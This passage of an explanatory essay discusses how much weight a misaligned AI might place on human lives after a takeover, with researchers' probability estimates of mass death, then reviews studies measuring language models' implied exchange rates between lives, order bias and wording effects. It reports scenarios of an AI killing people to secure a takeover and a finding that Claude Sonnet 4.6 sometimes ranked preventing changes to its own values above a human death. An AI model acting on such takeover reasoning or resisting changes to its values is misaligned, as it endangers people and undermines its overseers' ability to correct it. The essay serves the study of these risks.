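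An AI could also have slight preferences about Earth that are neither kind nor hostile, such as making it beautiful or filling it with intelligent life. If slight preferences can determine what happens, these can too. Greenblatt replies that even an AI that wanted to transform the planet could keep people alive somewhere else using a small share of its resources.

### When a month is expensive

Christiano's figures assume a patient AI with no serious rivals. If an AI instead valued results 5 percent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.4 percent of the total value by postponing everything for a month, which is four million times a billionth. Greenblatt notes that such impatience would also make an AI less interested in a long campaign to take over and more willing to accept a deal with people.

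Rivalry between AIs has a similar effect, as Christiano himself argued. Suppose two equal AIs double their resources every ten days, and each eventually gets a share of the universe proportional to its size. If one pauses for ten days to move people to safety, it ends up with a third of the universe instead of half. It loses a sixth of the universe, which is more than a hundred billion times a trillionth.

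An agreement between the two AIs to pause together would remove most of this disadvantage. Without one, even an AI that cared a lot about people might not pause. Feeding people would set an AI back much less than pausing for them. An AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on people at every doubling would, after a hundred doublings, be only one part in ten billion behind a rival that spent nothing on them.

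Killing people might also help an AI take over in the first place. If killing them raised the chance of success from 90 to 91 percent, it would be worth a hundredth of everything the AI stood to gain, and a tiny weight on human welfare would be too small to offset that. Greenblatt thinks small motivations would do little to prevent these deaths, although he also thinks keeping human allies for a while might help an AI.

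A small weight might also disappear as the AI rethinks its concepts. In the 2023 discussion, Oliver Habryka compared this to people giving up sacrifices to the gods because the gods no longer fitted their picture of the world, not because they had turned against them. An AI might similarly stop seeing why existing minds should matter more than better ones it could create. Another participant objected that an AI with some kindness would guide its own thinking so that it still recognised the result as kind. Habryka agreed that the result would seem fine to the AI, but expected it to horrify people.

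Greenblatt doubted Habryka's premise. He expected that most people, after long reflection, would still want to keep alive anyone who wanted to live. The dispute has the same structure as de Blanc's ontological crises, in which an agent's values depend on how it translates its old concepts into new ones. If the agent translates "existing people" badly, it could keep the weight at a trillionth and still give the people who actually exist no weight.

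### Estimates of how many people would die

Several participants have given rough guesses at the probabilities of what would happen *if* misaligned AIs took over. Some of these guesses are for the deaths of billions of people, and others are for human extinction.

| Who and when | Outcome, given a takeover | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Billions of people die | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, comment on Soares's essay | More than 99% of people die | 50% |
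| Greenblatt, same comment | Everyone dies | 33% |
| Greenblatt, after editing that comment | More than half of people die | 40% |
| Greenblatt, after editing that comment | More than 99% of people die | 20% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 essay | A large fraction die from industrial expansion | 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 essay | Extinction from any cause | 25% |
| Greenblatt, later comment on the 2025 essay | More than half die from industrial expansion | 35% |

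In the 2025 essay, Greenblatt expected about half of all people to die, averaging over the possibilities. He gave an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motivation would not be enough. The combined chance that the motivation exists and is enough is therefore about 70 percent.

Much of the 85 percent comes from trade. Aliens or other powerful agents might offer the AI something in exchange for keeping people alive, either directly or through acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. This gives people instrumental value but does not change their final weight in the utility function.

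In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough about people, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on them. He separately estimated a 75 percent chance that AIs would spend that much because of trade, provided that they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

Others were less hopeful. The reader who proposed the example with stars gave at most a 15 percent chance that AIs would care about people even a little for any reason, and only a 1 percent chance that training would make them value people in the right way. The reader argued that an AI trained that well probably wouldn't have taken over. Another reply to Greenblatt put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89 percent of the population, partly because a new discovery might disrupt an AI's understanding of the world and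 make it hostile.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* (2025), call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that the AI kills everyone, but they give no number. They also say the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not express complete certainty. In 2023, Soares conceded that people might get a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He had not thought much about the odds, because he cared more about who would control the rest of the universe.

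Shulman objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about distant galaxies, so anyone who warns the public has to get the probability of being killed right. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about that probability should not change what people do. In his view, a takeover would leave humanity without power and probably make the future much worse, even if nobody died.

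## Language models asked to trade human lives against other goods

So far, the weights have been numbers in a formula that somebody wrote. Developers don't write a utility function for a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They train it mostly on text, so the weight it gives people has to be inferred from its behavior, usually its answers to questions.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote one-sentence descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, which were leading systems in 2024.

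### From choices to exchange rates

A model may answer the same question differently from one time to the next. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in one order and ten in the other. They then fitted a random-utility model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that the language model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

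P = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the two averages are equal, P is a half. If they differ by exactly the amount of noise in the denominator, P is 84 percent. A computer adjusts every μ and σ until the predicted chances match the observed ones as closely as possible. About 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs were enough to fit all 500 outcomes.

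For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0 percent of choices between pairs not used in the fitting, compared with 50.3 percent for random answers. The utilities generally fitted the choices of more capable models better, and the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples.

The traveller's choices between lotteries revealed the gaps between her utilities for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. Mazeika and colleagues instead inferred the gaps from how consistently a model chooses, which can give a different answer. Someone who always takes 11 dollars over 10 would appear to value 11 far more, even if a dollar hardly matters to her. They also asked models about lotteries, and found that the fitted utility of a lottery was closer to its expected utility in more capable models. This is some evidence that the two methods agree.

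To compare lives, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from a given group:

U = a ln(N) + b

A number of lives in one group is worth the same as a number in another when the two groups' curves have the same height at those numbers. Suppose a is 1 for both Americans and Japanese, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese. One Japanese life then has the same utility as about 10 American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. If a were 0.2 for both, a difference of only 0.46 in b would give the same exchange rate. Small differences in fitted utility can therefore produce large exchange rates when a is small and the curves are flat.

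Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers implied trading roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. The answers also placed the model's own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Arctotherium later repeated the exercise with a similar method in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. According to an introduction to that post, the original ranking put Nigerian lives highest and American lives lowest, at a ratio of about 20 to 1.

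None of these rates implies a zero weight. If GPT-4o trades 10 American lives for one Japanese life, it still gives American lives a positive weight. If that weight were zero, *a* would be zero for Americans and their curve would be flat, so saving a million of them would be no better than saving one.

### Choosing a zero for the fitted scale

Like any utility scale, the fitted one has an arbitrary zero, so researchers have to choose where to put it. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, set "no change" at zero. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), which studies shopping choices, uses buying nothing as the zero, and *Social Priors* (2026), where models choose between tasks, uses opting out. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best.

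The table applies three conventions to an imaginary model.

| Outcome | "No change" at zero | Average outcome at zero | Worst at 0, best at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger dies | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Nothing changes | 0 | −1 | 0.29 |
| The model receives 100 dollars | 1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| A stranger's life is saved | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In the last column, a stranger's death has a value of zero, even though the model ranks it as the worst outcome. Someone who saw only that column might conclude that the model was indifferent to the death.

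The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports a more meaningful zero point, which separates experiences that are good for a model from those that are bad for it. But this zero applies to the model's own functional well-being, and a model at zero could still care a great deal about people.

A fitted utility gap also measures a preference only relative to noise, because multiplying every μ and σ by the same number leaves P unchanged. A model that puts little weight on a stranger's life can therefore produce the same choices as one that puts more weight on it but answers more erratically. An exchange rate between lives and money avoids part of this problem because it compares two goods on the same scale.

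### What a 50-50 result can show

A model that puts zero weight on human welfare should have no systematic preference between outcomes that differ only in human welfare. Suppose the only difference between two outcomes is that in one of them a stranger recovers from an illness. The model should choose each about half the time, and should still do so if a thousand strangers recover.

Suppose a model chooses the recovery in 10 of 20 trials. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate is 27 to 73 percent. To turn this into a weight, we need to compare the recovery with another good. Suppose the model chooses an extra 1,000 dollars over no change 84 percent of the time, so 1,000 dollars is worth one unit of noise. If the noise is the same in both questions and utility is linear in money, the recovery would be worth about 610 dollars at a rate of 73 percent and about minus 610 dollars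 at 27 percent. The result is compatible with any value in that range.

| Trials, half for each option | 95 percent interval for the true rate | Possible value of the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 to 73 percent | −610 to +610 dollars |
| 100 | 40 to 60 percent | −260 to +260 dollars |
| 1,000 | 46.9 to 53.1 percent | −79 to +79 dollars |
| 10,000 | 49.0 to 51.0 percent | −25 to +25 dollars |

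More trials narrow the range of possible weights but never reduce it to a single point, so a 50-50 result can limit the size of a weight but cannot prove that it is zero. With only twenty trials, a model that chose the recovery 60 percent of the time would have about an 87 percent chance of producing a result that we could not distinguish from indifference at the usual 5 percent level.

Raising the stakes can tighten the limit more than adding trials. If a thousand strangers recover and the model values each of them equally, an even split in 20 trials limits the value of one recovery to about 61 cents. The limit would be looser with a logarithmic curve like those fitted to GPT-4o, because a thousand recoveries would be worth much less than a thousand times one. If the utility function has a cap, a weight that is exactly zero at one level of welfare may not be zero at another.

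A model can also split its answers evenly for reasons other than indifference. A model that answers at random will split evenly on every question, which researchers can detect by including pairs with an obvious answer, such as $10,000 or $10. A model may refuse to rank human lives because it gives them great weight, but it will look indifferent if researchers count each refusal as half a vote for each option.

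A preference for whichever option comes first is harder to deal with. Suppose the recovery is worth half a unit of noise, so the model would choose it 69 percent of the time if position did not matter. Suppose the model also favours the first option by 3 units. It then chooses the recovery 99.98 percent of the time when it comes first and 0.6 percent when it comes second. The average is 50.3 percent, which shows almost no preference for the recovery.

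Mazeika and colleagues interpret such order effects as a way for models to express indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" whether 3,000 dollars or a car came first, but it consistently chose 10,000 dollars over the car and the car over 1,000 dollars. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was nearly indifferent at 3,000 dollars. But a mild preference combined with a stronger habit of answering "A" would produce the same pattern, so it does not establish a weight of exactly zero.

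Later studies still find position effects. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports order bias in every model tested, and in some smaller ones the bias was too strong to fit a choice model. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) leaves DeepSeek out of one comparison because it picked the same position whichever option was there. Reporting results for each order, as well as their average, would at least reveal such cases.

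### How the wording changes the rates

The original question did not say that choosing one group meant the other would die. A reader reran the experiment with the released code and changed each option to describe both who was saved and who died. The rates for GPT-4o then moved much closer to one.

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | With the deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
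| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The reader suspected that models had treated the options as two pieces of news and chosen the more welcome one. News that someone in a poor country has survived a terminal illness may be more surprising than the same news from a rich country, and may suggest that medicine in the poor country has improved. A model could prefer the news from the poor country for that reason while giving the two lives equal weight.

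The paper's lead author replied that the questions were meant to be about news relative to an assumed state of the world, and agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether the options excluded each other. He argued that stating the deaths changes which worlds are being compared, so the utilities should not be exactly the same. He added that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one. These replies defend the measurements but weaken the claim that GPT-4o would sacrifice 10 Americans for one Japanese person, since that claim requires the outcomes to differ only in who lives. The published version notes a related limitation, which is that a model may assign little utility to hearing that cancer has been cured if it already believes so.

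The answer format also affects the results. When other researchers let GPT-4o choose a "neutral" option, it consistently valued human lives equally. The neutral answers alone cannot show whether this is its real view, which the forced choice had hidden by turning tiny leanings into a ranking, or a learned habit of declining to rank groups of people.

Mazeika and colleagues tested their results against changes of wording. Utilities were highly correlated across seven languages, prompts with typing errors, and different labels for the options. But particular exchange rates can still change a great deal even when utilities are highly correlated across hundreds of outcomes.

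Trhlik and colleagues asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall order of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of about 1.9.

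Some pairs varied far more, by a factor of 38 at the 95th percentile. Part of this variation may arise because Trhlik and colleagues divide one utility by another, measuring both from "no change". If the second utility is close to zero, a slight shift in it can greatly change the ratio.

For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to its own values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to determine whether the setting changed the model's preferences or its prediction of what the user expects. In either case, a weight measured in one setting may not predict the weight in another.

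### Allocation games and real tasks

Economists often estimate concern for others by asking people to divide money. Suppose a player's utility is her own payoff plus k times another player's. If she gives up $1 to give the other player $3, but not to give them $2, k is between 1/3 and 1/2. If she won't give up a cent to give the other player $1 million, k is at most one in a hundred million.

For a language model, the meaning of the first term, its own payoff, is unclear. We know roughly what a dollar is worth to a person, but a chatbot usually cannot spend one. A model that gives all the money away might put a large weight on the other player's payoff or no weight on its own. Even a precise estimate of k from such a game would be hard to interpret without evidence that the model puts some weight on its own payoff. Mazeika and colleagues note that earlier budget-allocation experiments found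 fairly rational choices, but in only a handful of scenarios.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between real tasks and then perform the one they chose. They found stable preferences, including one for leisure, which became stronger and more coherent in more capable models. *Social Priors* adapts the method by offering the same task with different beneficiaries, such as a user who needs the result, a third party, or nobody.

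That design comes close to testing for a zero coefficient, since the work stays the same and only the benefit to people changes. A model with no concern for users should be as willing to write a tedious report that nobody will read as one that somebody needs. A preference for the useful report would not prove that the model cares about users for their own sake, because a model trained to be helpful might choose it out of habit.

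### When a preference does not become a motive

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. They first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices, slightly more than for GPT-4o.

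Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt used an outcome that ranked high in that model's own choices, and the other used one that ranked low. Three AI judges, who could not see the promised outcome, compared the two pieces of work. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice the difference.

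| What differed between the prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2 percent |
| A plea for effort against none | 76.8 percent |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2 percent |
| A harmful cause against no cause | 40.5 percent |

The first result's confidence interval, 48.7 to 53.6 percent, includes an even split. We might conclude from this experiment alone that the models gave the outcomes almost no weight, but we would conclude from the forced choices alone that they had strong and orderly preferences about whose lives to save.

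The null result does not prove the weight is zero either. A model might not believe that the sponsor exists, or might make its usual best effort whatever the stakes unless the prompt urges it to try harder. But the models did respond when the promised consequence was harmful, so they were not simply ignoring that part of the prompt. Other evidence of a link between values and behaviour is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but that effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it.

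Mazeika and colleagues offer two reasons to think the utilities they estimated for language models are more than a summary of the models' answers. In the largest models, a simple statistical tool could predict the utilities from the model's internal activity. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the best models named their highest-utility outcome more than 60 percent of the time. The first finding shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it to decide what to do. The second covers free-form answers, which differ greatly from long tasks with real consequences.

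A single utility function may not be the best summary of a model's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings predict those choices better than one. A model that switched between two rankings, one favouring a group of people and the other opposing it, could split its answers evenly. A single utility function fitted to those answers would then give the group a weight of about zero, although neither ranking did.
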